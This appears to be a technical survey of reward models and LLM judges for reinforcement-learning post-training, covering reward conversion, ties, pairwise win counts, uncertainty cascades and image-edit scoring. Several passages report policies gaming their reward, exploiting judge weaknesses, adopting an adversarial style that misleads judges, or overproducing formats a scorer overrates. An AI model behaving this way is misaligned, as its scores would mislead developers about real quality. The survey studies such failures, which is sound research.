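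At equal running time on AIME 2025, combining votes with discriminative scores beat Heimdall, a generative verifier, by up to 15.3%, even though Heimdall's results also took the votes into account. The 15.3% difference occurred when each method had 13.8 minutes per problem. Writing one solution and checking it twice with Heimdall takes 825 seconds, which is all of that time, while the other method can write and score 16 solutions. The difference therefore mostly reflects the advantage of having 16 solutions instead of one. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall can check four solutions, it falls to 2.8%, less than one problem in a contest of 30.

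When Heimdall checks each solution twice, the discriminative combination does better than the generative verifier up to 22.5 minutes per problem, or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Beyond that, extra solutions add little and the generative verifier does better. When Heimdall checks each solution only once, the combination does better at every number of solutions tested, up to 128. These times are for a single H100. With many processors, Heimdall could check all the solutions at once, which would make the wait much shorter but leave the number of operations the same.

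Both comparisons depend on answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two dinner plans are almost never identical, so majority voting can't choose between them. A discriminative model that ranks them by itself is using best-of-N, which did worse than voting on AIME. Majority voting also can't separate two responses with the same final answer when one is clear and the other is barely readable, but a preference model in reinforcement learning has to score that difference.

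## Turning a written verdict into a training reward

A judge that reliably picks the better of two responses can still train a policy badly, because turning its output into a reward can discard much of what it got right. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response in a group, and the differences between those numbers determine what the policy learns. A generative judge produces a choice between two responses, a grade on a short scale, or the probability of a word such as "Yes".

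### Three eights and a seven

Suppose the policy writes four dinner plans for the sixty-dollar request, and a judge grades them 8, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. Subtracting the average, 7.75, from each grade leaves +0.25 for each of the first three plans and −0.75 for the last. If one of the first three fits the budget and the other two cost 63 dollars, all three still get the same +0.25. If the fourth plan had also received an 8, all four differences would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt.

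GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43 here, which gives +0.58 and −1.73. Grades of 8, 8, 8 and 1 give the same values, so the division removes the difference between a slightly weaker last plan and a terrible one. The training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) preserve that difference by leaving out the division. With either method, the three plans graded 8 still get the same value as each other.

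A tie does less harm when a second reward separates the responses. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score for a written plan with a check of whether another program could carry out the plan. It proves that if the judge gives every plan in a group the same score, the ranking depends only on that check.

Nearly equal scores cause a milder problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across the policy's responses. High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a model can order every pair correctly with only tiny gaps between the scores. A less accurate model with wider gaps may therefore improve the policy faster.

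### How often grades tie

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, counted tied rewards during training on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the response met. When each criterion received a true-or-false verdict, 26 to 38% of the pairs in a group of eight responses had identical rewards. In 3 to 8% of the groups, all eight rewards were identical.

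Checking all the criteria in one call saves computation but can produce many more ties. With a 3-billion-parameter judge on the science questions, the share of groups with no signal rose from 3–5% to 25–34%. That judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria early and midway through the list.

Grading each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. The resulting policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as the judge but only three of eight with the smaller judge. Most of the gains were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B's grades also agreed less well with the reference labels than its true-or-false verdicts did, although the two agreement figures are not quite comparable because a grade that is one point off counts as 90% correct.

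A scale with more points doesn't help when the judge can't distinguish between the options. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two Gemini models evaluate descriptions of a simulated lunar landing by grading them individually, comparing them in pairs, or ranking them in groups. When the true outcomes were nearly equal, accuracy was close to chance in all three formats. If the judge must still pick a winner, its choice is nearly random, but the policy is trained on it as if it were a real preference.

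### Probabilities near 0 and 1

The probability of a verdict token can help avoid ties because it can take any value between 0 and 1, but written reasoning largely removes this advantage by pushing most probabilities close to 0 or 1. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained a judge that analyses one response at a time. Of the probabilities it gave to a positive label, 42.3% were at or below 0.1, 46.0% were at or above 0.9, and only 11.7% were in between.

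The judge's analysis usually determines its verdict. Once the judge has written that a menu is 3 dollars over budget, a "No" is almost certain, just as it is for a menu that is 30 dollars over. Both menus might get a reward of 0.01, even though the first only needs a cheaper dessert and the second has to be planned again.

### Better rankings, similar policies

Wang and colleagues also built a discriminative model and a generative judge on Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference labels. The generative judge was clearly better at ranking pairs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it had also learned from the annotators' written explanations, which the discriminative model never received. They then used each to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. For the generative judge, the reward was the probability that a response beat a reference answer from the current policy.

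Most of the advantage disappeared. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a policy's answers beat those of a fixed model, the two policies scored 31.4% and 30.5%. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the generative judge led by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on three of the other four tests.

The conversion into a number can't be the only reason for such results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes creative-writing policies trained with online direct preference optimisation, which uses the judge's choice between two fresh responses directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. The average gap was 126 Elo points when each policy was at its best, which means the higher-rated policy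 would win about two comparisons in three.

Training a judge for longer could also make it a worse source of reward. A policy trained with a reasoning judge at 79.2% accuracy was better than one trained with a later version of the same judge at 82.3%. This may be because the judge's accuracy on human stories doesn't carry over to the policy's own stories, which change as the policy learns.

The reference that rated these policies was an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A different judge preferred the answer-only side in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. High ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

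*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses, while those trained with reasoning judges also did well under a separate reference judge. But the policies trained with reasoning judges got their strong results on Arena-Hard-V2, which a language model scores, partly by writing in an adversarial style that misled other judges too. Neither experiment shows which kind of judge produces policies that people would prefer.

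### Counting wins

The remedy in *RRC* uses the judge only to compare responses and builds the reward from the results. In the version with anchors, a fixed model writes n reference responses to each prompt before training. The judge compares every new response with each anchor, and

reward = 0.1 × number of anchors beaten

Suppose there are ten anchors and the four dinner plans beat 7, 5, 4 and 2 of them. Their rewards are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting the average leaves +0.25, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.25. Every verdict was a choice between two menus, but together the verdicts give each plan a different value.

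The anchors come from a fixed model because anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, and the reward for an unchanged response would fall. But once the policy beats every fixed anchor every time, its responses tie again. *RankBuffer* (2026) uses a similar method but maintains its store of anchors during training.

The other version in *RRC* has no anchors. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. The results can form a cycle. To break it, the method repeats each comparison, fixes the preferences with the clearest majorities first, and drops any that would contradict them. Leaving this step out lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 with the larger.

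The next table shows results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering. Scores are percentages, and times are for the whole training run on the same hardware.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard V2 | MATH-500 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Wins against the other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
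| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Wins against eight anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Extra judging doesn't explain the whole gain. With the smaller reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as the ranking methods and averaged the results. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was 30.1%, compared with 35.8% for anchors and 36.4% for wins within the group. Developers can also turn a discriminative model's scores into ranks, or count how many anchors they exceed, with almost no extra computation. The experiments didn't test this, so they don't show how much of the gain it would bring.

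### How many comparisons, and in which order

*RRC* uses anchors to save comparisons, which works only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as other responses in the group. For a group of eight responses, the limit is three anchors. The experiments used eight, which required 64 comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing all the responses with one another takes 28. The anchor runs were still faster, perhaps because the judge can compare a response with its anchors as soon as that response is finished.

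| Method | Comparisons for N responses | N = 8 | N = 16 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | a win count for each response |
| Eight anchors | 8N | 64 | 128 | a win count for each response |
| Merge sort | about N log₂ N | at most 17 | at most 49 | a full order, if the judge is consistent |
| Circle of neighbours | N | 8 | 16 | two comparisons for each response |
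| Knockout tournament | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | a winner |

A knockout tournament is enough for best-of-N, which only needs one winner. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) compares judges using knockouts of eight responses, because a full reinforcement learning run for each judge would take too much compute. A knockout gives only a crude training reward, since four of the eight responses lose in the first round and tie for last place.

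Pairwise judges can also favour whichever response they read first, or second. If a judge always picked the first, placing the responses in random order, as Wang and colleagues did, would make its verdicts random. This prevents a systematic advantage but leaves noise in the reward. Judging each pair in both orders exposes the bias, because the two verdicts contradict each other. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses this method, which doubles the number of judgements, and drops pairs whose verdicts cancel out. The circular comparisons in Nemotron 3 Nano need no extra judgements, but they present each pair in only one order.

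*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used a bonus to train reasoning judges to be consistent. A correct verdict earned 1 point, or 2 if the judge's majority verdicts were right in both orders of the two responses. The bonus had practically no effect because it doubled every correct reward in a group at once, and GRPO cancelled the doubling when it divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

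### Training the analysis on the comparison itself

A pointwise judge avoids order bias and needs only N judgements for N responses. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, train one whose analyses serve the same objective as a discriminative model's scores. The judge writes several analyses of each response, and p is the average probability of "Yes" after them. Then

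P(B beats A) = p(B) / (p(B) + p(A))

This is Bradley and Terry's original formula, with p as each response's strength. Suppose four analyses of menu B, the preferred one, give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four analyses of menu A give 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so the judge gives B a 70% chance of winning.

Training raises that chance in proportion to two weights, one for the pair and one for each analysis. The pair's weight is 0.3, the probability the judge gave to the wrong outcome, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Each analysis's weight is its share of its menu's total "Yes" probability. The analysis of A that missed the overspending has 0.9 out of 1.2, or 75%, so for A, training mostly makes that analysis less likely. For B, training makes all four analyses more likely, most of all the one that led to 0.9.

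Feng and colleagues compared this method with others on four backbones of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Helpful and harmless chat | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, Bradley-Terry loss | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| Pairwise answer-only judge | 68.0 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge, rewarded for correct verdicts | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
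| Pointwise reasoning judge, rewarded for correct order | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

The weight of the pair matters a great deal. Without it, accuracy in mathematics on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 81.6% to 62.1%.

The two judges rewarded for verdicts look implausibly weak, with mathematics scores close to chance. They started training without any example analyses, and formatting errors caused some of their failures. The released RM-R1 judge was first trained on such examples, and it also scored only 55.0% on these mathematics pairs, although a version of RM-R1 of the same size did better on the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench. The comparison with the discriminative model is more informative, and it shows gains of 2 to 5 points.

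Feng and colleagues tested accuracy on pairs and did not train a policy. Their judge produces a number for each response, as reinforcement learning requires, but with one analysis per response that number could still be close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is in training.

### What developers report using

For open-ended tasks, several developers use generative judges and convert their verdicts into rewards with a simple rule. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on the CompassMax-V3-Thinking model from the online retailer Shopee, describes an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that answers "A", "B" or "tie". When a reference answer is available, a response gets 1 if it is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. Counting a tie as a success avoids forcing a choice between equally good answers, but if every response in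 a group matches the reference, they all get 1 and the policy has no differences in reward to learn from.

The 2026 reports on Step 3.5 Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 likewise describe pairwise judges. A judge's verdict is often only part of the final reward. While training Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA found that responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the answer, which was not part of the judge's input. It added a length adjustment that averages zero within each group and gives a bonus for brevity only to high-quality answers. One of the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs instead subtracts up to 0.25 from the reward of responses that exceed 32,768 tokens and score no higher than their group's average. When all the rewards in a group tie, every response is at the average, so the penalty applies to all the overlong ones, and length alone determines what the policy learns from that group.

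## Calling the expensive judge only when needed

Many pairs of responses are easy to rank, and writing an analysis of them seldom changes the verdict. A cascade avoids most of that writing. A cheap scorer handles every case, an uncertainty estimate picks out the doubtful ones, and a reasoning judge decides only those. (*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) covers a related idea, choosing among several reward models.) The expected cost of a case is

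cost = cheap scorer's cost + share passed on × judge's cost

The 8-billion-parameter models from the earlier example, with 0.04 seconds for each score, give a sense of the savings.

| Share passed on | Seconds per case, one at a time | Processor seconds per case, in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.056 |
| 30% | 1.39 | 0.088 |
| Judge alone on every case | 4.5 | 0.16 |

If the judge works on cases one at a time, sending it only 10% of them saves almost 90% of the time. In batches, the judge takes only four times as long as the scorer, so sending it 30% of cases saves less than half the time, and a cascade that sends it more than 75% takes longer than using the judge for everything.

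The gain in accuracy is the share of cases passed to the judge times the difference between the two models' accuracy on those cases. If the scorer is right on 60% of those cases and the judge on 85%, passing on 30% of all cases adds 7.5 points. The uncertainty estimate has to select cases that the scorer gets wrong and the judge gets right, but some hard cases are hard for both.

### Two reasons for doubt

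A reward model can be unsure because people themselves would disagree, or because the responses are unlike anything in its training data. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, measured these two kinds of uncertainty separately. Their model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and the standard deviation reflects disagreement among people. To detect unfamiliar responses, they trained three such models with different random seeds and measured the largest gap between their scores. They discarded doubtful scores instead of sending those cases to a more expensive judge.

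Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send only unfamiliar cases to the strong LLM judge, since a judge can't settle a matter of taste. Their fast model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, reads a prompt with two responses and outputs the estimated difference in reward. They chose a pairwise model because pointwise scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which makes disagreement between two models hard to interpret.

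Reinforcement learning can work from these differences alone. In RLOO, a relative of GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. That equals

advantage(i) = average of r(i) − r(j) over all other responses j

so each difference can come from whichever model is better placed to judge that pair. Suppose the fast model puts menu A 0.7 above menu B and 0.2 above a third menu, C, and puts C 0.5 above B. The advantages are +0.45 for A, −0.60 for B and +0.15 for C. If the comparison of A with B is doubtful, the judge decides it. A verdict for B replaces the +0.7 with −2, the fixed value that Xu and colleagues give to a loss, and the advantages become −0.90, +0.75 and +0.15.

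To measure unfamiliarity, they use a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, a type of output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. After training, one more pass over the training pairs builds a matrix Σ that records which directions of the hidden state those pairs cover. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a fixed random transformation of the pair's hidden state and λ is a scaling factor. The value is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and rises for unfamiliar ones. It needs no second model, and adding it changed the fast model's overall accuracy by less than a point.

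### Doubtful pairs against random pairs

Xu and colleagues sent pairs whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For comparison, they also sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows percent accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Share sent to the judge | All pairs, doubtful sent | All pairs, random sent | Hard pairs, doubtful sent | Hard pairs, random sent |
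|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The cascade gets about 69% of the improvement that the judge alone would bring, with 44% of the calls. On RewardBench, a similar share of calls raised accuracy from the fast model's 87.3% to 91.6%, close to the judge's 92.3%.

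The judge also takes longer on doubtful pairs. With 44% of pairs sent to the judge, the RM-Bench run took 3,007 seconds when those pairs were doubtful and 2,615 when they were random. Routing doubtful pairs beats random routing by 4.8 points for the same number of judge calls, but by only about 2 points for the same running time, based on interpolation between the measured results.

Sending doubtful pairs to the judge had a small effect on the trained policy. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 19,000 prompts with four responses each. They tested it on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The policy won 28.1% of comparisons when only the fast model supplied rewards, 29.8% when the most doubtful 18% of pairs went to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar share was sent at random. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points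 either way. Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy with the judge deciding every pair, so it's unclear how much improvement was possible.

The share of pairs sent to the judge depends on the data as well as the threshold. The same threshold sent 44% of RM-Bench pairs to the judge but only 9% of pairs during policy training, presumably because those responses were more like the preference model's training data.

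### One model that decides whether to reason

Zhu and colleagues combine both stages in a single judge, CAMEL. It first outputs "A" or "B", and its confidence is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two labels. If the difference is at least 5, meaning the chosen label has a probability of at least 99.3%, the judge stops. Otherwise it writes a reflection and gives a second verdict.

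A model that has already answered "A" may learn to just defend that answer. To discourage this, Zhu and colleagues used every training pair twice, once with "A" filled in as the first verdict and once with "B", and rewarded only the final verdict. This seems to have made little difference. A judge that always reflected and was trained without this step averaged 82.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 82.9% for CAMEL.

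| Version of CAMEL | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Reflects when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always reflects | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

The paper's headline figure of 82.9% comes from the version that always reflects. The gated version gets about 70% of the gain from reflection, but it skips reflection least often on the hardest problems. It reflected on 33% of pairs in RewardBench, 41% in RM-Bench and 66% in JudgeBench.

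Some of the gain may only make up for a weak first verdict, which the reinforcement learning never rewards. Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a version that gives only a verdict. It scored 83.5% on RM-Bench, higher than the gated judge, but only 62.9% on JudgeBench.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between answers, instead of a probability, to decide when to reason at length. The model produces five short answers in parallel, and if at least four match, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several full chains of thought, and a small discriminative model picks the best. On MATH, 58% of the problems needed no chain of thought. Accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 75.2% when the model reasoned about every problem, perhaps because needless reasoning introduces mistakes. The paper's text reports savings of 62% in time and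 49% in operations, but its table shows time falling from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and operations from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion, or about a third each.

Agreement between answers is probably a weaker sign of correctness for verdicts than for mathematics problems. Wrong solutions to a mathematics problem can end in many different numbers, so four of them rarely match by chance. A judge that picked "A" or "B" at random would still produce four or more matching answers 37.5% of the time. If menu A's polish made the judge choose it in 90% of short answers, the test would accept A 92% of the time.

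### When confidence is a good guide

*WildReward* (2026) offers some support for using the gap between a discriminative model's scores for two responses as a measure of its confidence. It converts the gap into a probability, which differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3 points on average on the Normal pairs of RM-Bench.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that starts with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. Pairs Jev was unsure about went to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade sent GPT-6 31% of 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. Jev's fee is under 1% of GPT-6's, so the formula predicts a cost of about 32%. The actual figure is presumably higher because the pairs sent to GPT-6 cost more than average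 to judge.

The savings depend on how many pairs the first stage can judge confidently. On two new sets of problems with objectively correct answers, the same kind of cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs, saving only a quarter of the fee. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a weak first stage was so rarely confident that the gate sent 92 to 100% of the items to the expensive judge.

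### Confident mistakes

A surface pattern that misleads a discriminative model can also make it confident. If polish raises A's score to 3 points above B's, the model gives A a 95% chance of being better. A gate based on the score gap then accepts that result without calling the judge, so the prices are never added up.

Zhu and colleagues counted such mistakes in CAMEL's first verdicts, then made the judge reflect on them anyway to see how many it corrected.

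| Benchmark | Error rate when confident | Error rate when unsure | Share of all errors that were confident | Confident errors that reflection would correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 3.0% | 19.0% | 25% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 12.5% | 37.3% | 32% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 22.9% | 42.9% | 21% | 8 of 48 |

Between a fifth and a third of the errors therefore never reached the second stage. On RM-Bench, reflection would have corrected 44% of these errors. In one JudgeBench example, two solutions to a chemistry problem agree until the last step, where one miscalculates a fourth root. The judge chose the wrong solution with 99.9% probability. When the researchers made it reflect, it recalculated the root and changed its verdict.

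Misleading style makes errors harder to detect. Li and colleagues calculated how often one of Jev's errors had lower confidence than one of its correct verdicts, which would be 50% by chance. This happened 84% of the time for pairs with matched styles and 76% of the time for pairs in which the wrong response had the richer style. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. When their cascade sent 44% of all pairs to the judge, it achieved 94% of the possible improvement on Easy pairs, 77% on Normal pairs and 60% on Hard pairs.

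In reinforcement learning, the policy can make the scorer's confident mistakes more common, because it learns to produce whatever the scorer overrates. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained policies with groups of five reward models and found that disagreement within the group didn't prevent this when all five shared a bias. About 8% of the responses in one preference dataset were lists, but about half of the policy's responses were lists after training with the group's average score. The paper suggests that measures based on distance from the training data, like the one Xu and colleagues later used, might do better.

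Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose five reward models all give menu A a score of 2.1. Its true quality could be 2.1, or it could be 1.1 with all five models adding a point for polish. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. That requires outside evidence, such as the total from a program that adds up the prices.

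A language-model judge may share too many of Jev's errors to provide that evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on rubric criteria that people had also rated. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Even with the best thresholds, cascades from Jev to these judges were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may come from rating conventions that the human raters followed but the judges were not given. A stronger judge helps more where answers are objectively right or wrong. When people reviewed 69 JudgeBench items on which Jev or GPT-6 disagreed with the benchmark's label, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

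None of these experiments measured confidence separately for budgets, word limits or required counts. The closest evidence is from mathematics, code and logic, where Jev was 7 to 28 points less accurate than GPT-6 but also tended to be less confident. On JudgeBench, the cascade sent 65% of the pairs to GPT-6 and closed 94% of the accuracy gap. An uncertainty estimate can therefore catch many reasoning errors when the whole task looks difficult.

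A dinner plan looks like the ordinary chat that is common in preference data, so a measure of unfamiliarity would probably be low. It would also be about the same for the 63-dollar menu and its nearly identical 58-dollar copy. Developers could instead send every prompt that contains a numerical limit to the judge, however confident the scorer is. That would catch the dinner plan, but it would miss prompts whose constraints aren't numerical, such as a guest's nut allergy mentioned in passing.

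## Training on written explanations and scoring without them

A cascade leaves most decisions to the discriminative scorer, including those it gets wrong with confidence. Other methods, such as the Joint Reward Modeling that Yang and colleagues developed for image editing, improve the scorer itself by training it on written explanations, then have it score without writing any.

### Judging an edited picture

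Suppose a user asks an image editor to remove a woman standing beside a car and change nothing else. The editor may leave the woman in, or it may remove her but change the lettering on the shop sign behind her. The second fault resembles the overspent menu. The edited picture can look perfect by itself, and a judge can find the fault only by comparing the whole picture with the original and the instruction.

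*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditReward-Bench, a benchmark for such judgements. Eleven image-editing models produced the pictures. For each instruction, two experts discussed five results and agreed on a ranking. The rankings gave 3,072 pairs, with 944 on following the instruction, 890 on leaving the rest of the picture intact, and 1,238 on overall quality.

The same paper introduces EditScore, a family of generative judges. An EditScore model writes its reasoning, then gives two grades out of 25, one for carrying out the instruction without unrequested changes and one for realism. The final score is the square root of the product of the two grades, so grades of 25 and 4 give only 10. The models learned from grades and reasons that GPT-4.1 wrote.

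EditReward (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, is a discriminative model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes text and pictures as input. It outputs separate scores for instruction following and visual quality, and the researchers trained it on more than 200,000 preference pairs based on human grades. When two pictures tied overall but each was better on one of the two scored qualities, they used the pair twice with opposite labels. The two copies pull the score difference in opposite directions, so together they work much like a label for a tie.

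On the overall-quality pairs, EditReward is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the 8-billion-parameter EditScore. Writing an analysis helps the generative judges only a little, raising GPT-5's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% and that of a 7-billion-parameter EditScore from 62.1% to 65.9%.

Part of EditReward's lead probably comes from the scoring format. The benchmark counts a tie as an error, and a judge that grades in whole numbers produces more ties than a scalar model. Widening the smaller EditScore's scale from 10 points to 25 raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a larger gain than the reasoning gave, and averaging four grades added another 6.8. Even so, the largest EditScore, with 72 billion parameters and four analyses per picture, reached only 76.3%.

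EditReward's training data may also have given it an advantage. The data includes 606 instructions from GEdit-Bench and 737 from ImgEdit-Bench, and Luo and colleagues drew tasks for their benchmark from both collections. Wu and colleagues made a different benchmark, also called EditReward-Bench, in which a model must rank two, three or four pictures without a mistake. GPT-5 scores 37.8% on it and EditReward scores 36.8%.

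The order reverses when GPT-5 can compare the pictures directly. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2), collected 1,000 pairs of edits on which human experts strongly agreed. For edits of a single picture, GPT-5 was right 74.3% of the time when it saw both results together, compared with 67.2% for EditReward. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade each picture separately, its accuracy fell to 62.7%. Neither kind of model is always better at this task, even though the task depends on comparing distant parts of two pictures.

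### One backbone and two heads

Joint Reward Modeling starts from a discriminative model similar to EditReward but built on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers add a special token to the input, and the model computes its scores from that token's final hidden state. The ranking loss treats each score as a bell curve instead of a single value. The less certain the scores are, the closer the predicted preference is to 50%.

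The model also has a language head, which learns to write an explanation of the grade. The two losses are combined as

total loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × language loss

with α = 0.7. The language loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of the explanation. Both losses change the same backbone.

GPT-5 wrote the explanations for 200,000 of EditReward's training samples. For instruction following, it received the original and edited pictures, the instruction and the human grade from 1 to 4, and had to justify that grade. It marked the edited regions with boxes, discussed each region, and assessed the picture as a whole, including whether the background was preserved. A separate explanation covered lighting, texture and visible flaws.

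An explanation for the street scene might read "The woman is gone and the pavement looks natural, but the sign has changed," while a preference label would record only that this picture lost to another. To predict the word "sign" in the explanation, the backbone has to represent the difference between the original sign and the changed one, and the scalar head can then learn to use that information.

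The model scores a picture with its language head switched off. The backbone makes one pass and the scalar head returns the scores, as in a model trained only to rank. Developers can switch the language head back on to see an explanation, but this doesn't change the scores.

### Which part of the text helps

Yang and colleagues trained several versions on the same samples and changed only the text. The next table shows their percentage accuracy on the overall-quality pairs of Luo and colleagues' benchmark and on the editing pairs of MMRB2.

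| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, ranking only | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Explanations shuffled among samples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Explanations written without seeing the grade | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Explanations that justify the grade | 85.1 | 69.3 |

The captions describe the two pictures and the main change without judging the result. They account for 3.1 points of the full method's 5.9-point gain on EditReward-Bench, so about half of the improvement comes from learning to describe the edit. Evaluation adds most of the rest. Showing GPT-5 the human grade adds only 1.1 points, or about 14 pairs out of 1,238, which could be chance. The explanations therefore don't seem to help mainly by restating the label.

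Shuffling the explanations lowered accuracy to 10.9 points below the ranking-only model. Yang and colleagues conclude that the text must match the sample, and the result does show that not just any extra text helps. But some drop was to be expected, because the language loss, weighted at 0.7, trained the backbone to describe the wrong pictures. The caption results better indicate how much evaluation adds to plain description.

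The exact weight α matters less than having some language loss. Accuracy is already 83.2% with α = 0.3. With α = 0.9, it is 84.7% on EditReward-Bench and 70.9% on MMRB2, the highest of any setting there.

The trained scorer is also more accurate on this test than GPT-5, which wrote the explanations used in training. This is possible because the human labels determine which picture should score higher, and GPT-5 explains why.

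The evidence is weakest on global consistency. EditReward-Bench has 890 pairs about leaving the rest of the picture intact, but Yang and colleagues report no accuracy on them for their own model or for EditReward. Neither model scores this quality separately, and the instruction-following score is supposed to cover unrequested changes. On the instruction-following pairs, their model leads EditReward by only 2.2 points, 85.4% to 83.2%. Its larger lead in overall quality could come from noticing altered backgrounds or from judging realism better. GPT-5 may also be a poor teacher of consistency, since it judges only 66.9% of those 890 pairs correctly.

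### The same backbone and a trained image editor

Because EditReward uses an older backbone, Yang and colleagues also trained their method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows those results alongside the ones for the newer backbone, in percent.

| Backbone | Reward model | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EditScore, average of four grades | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EditReward | 79.2 | 65.7 |
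| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Joint Reward Modeling | 83.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | EditScore, one grade | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ranking only | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Joint Reward Modeling | 85.1 | 69.3 |

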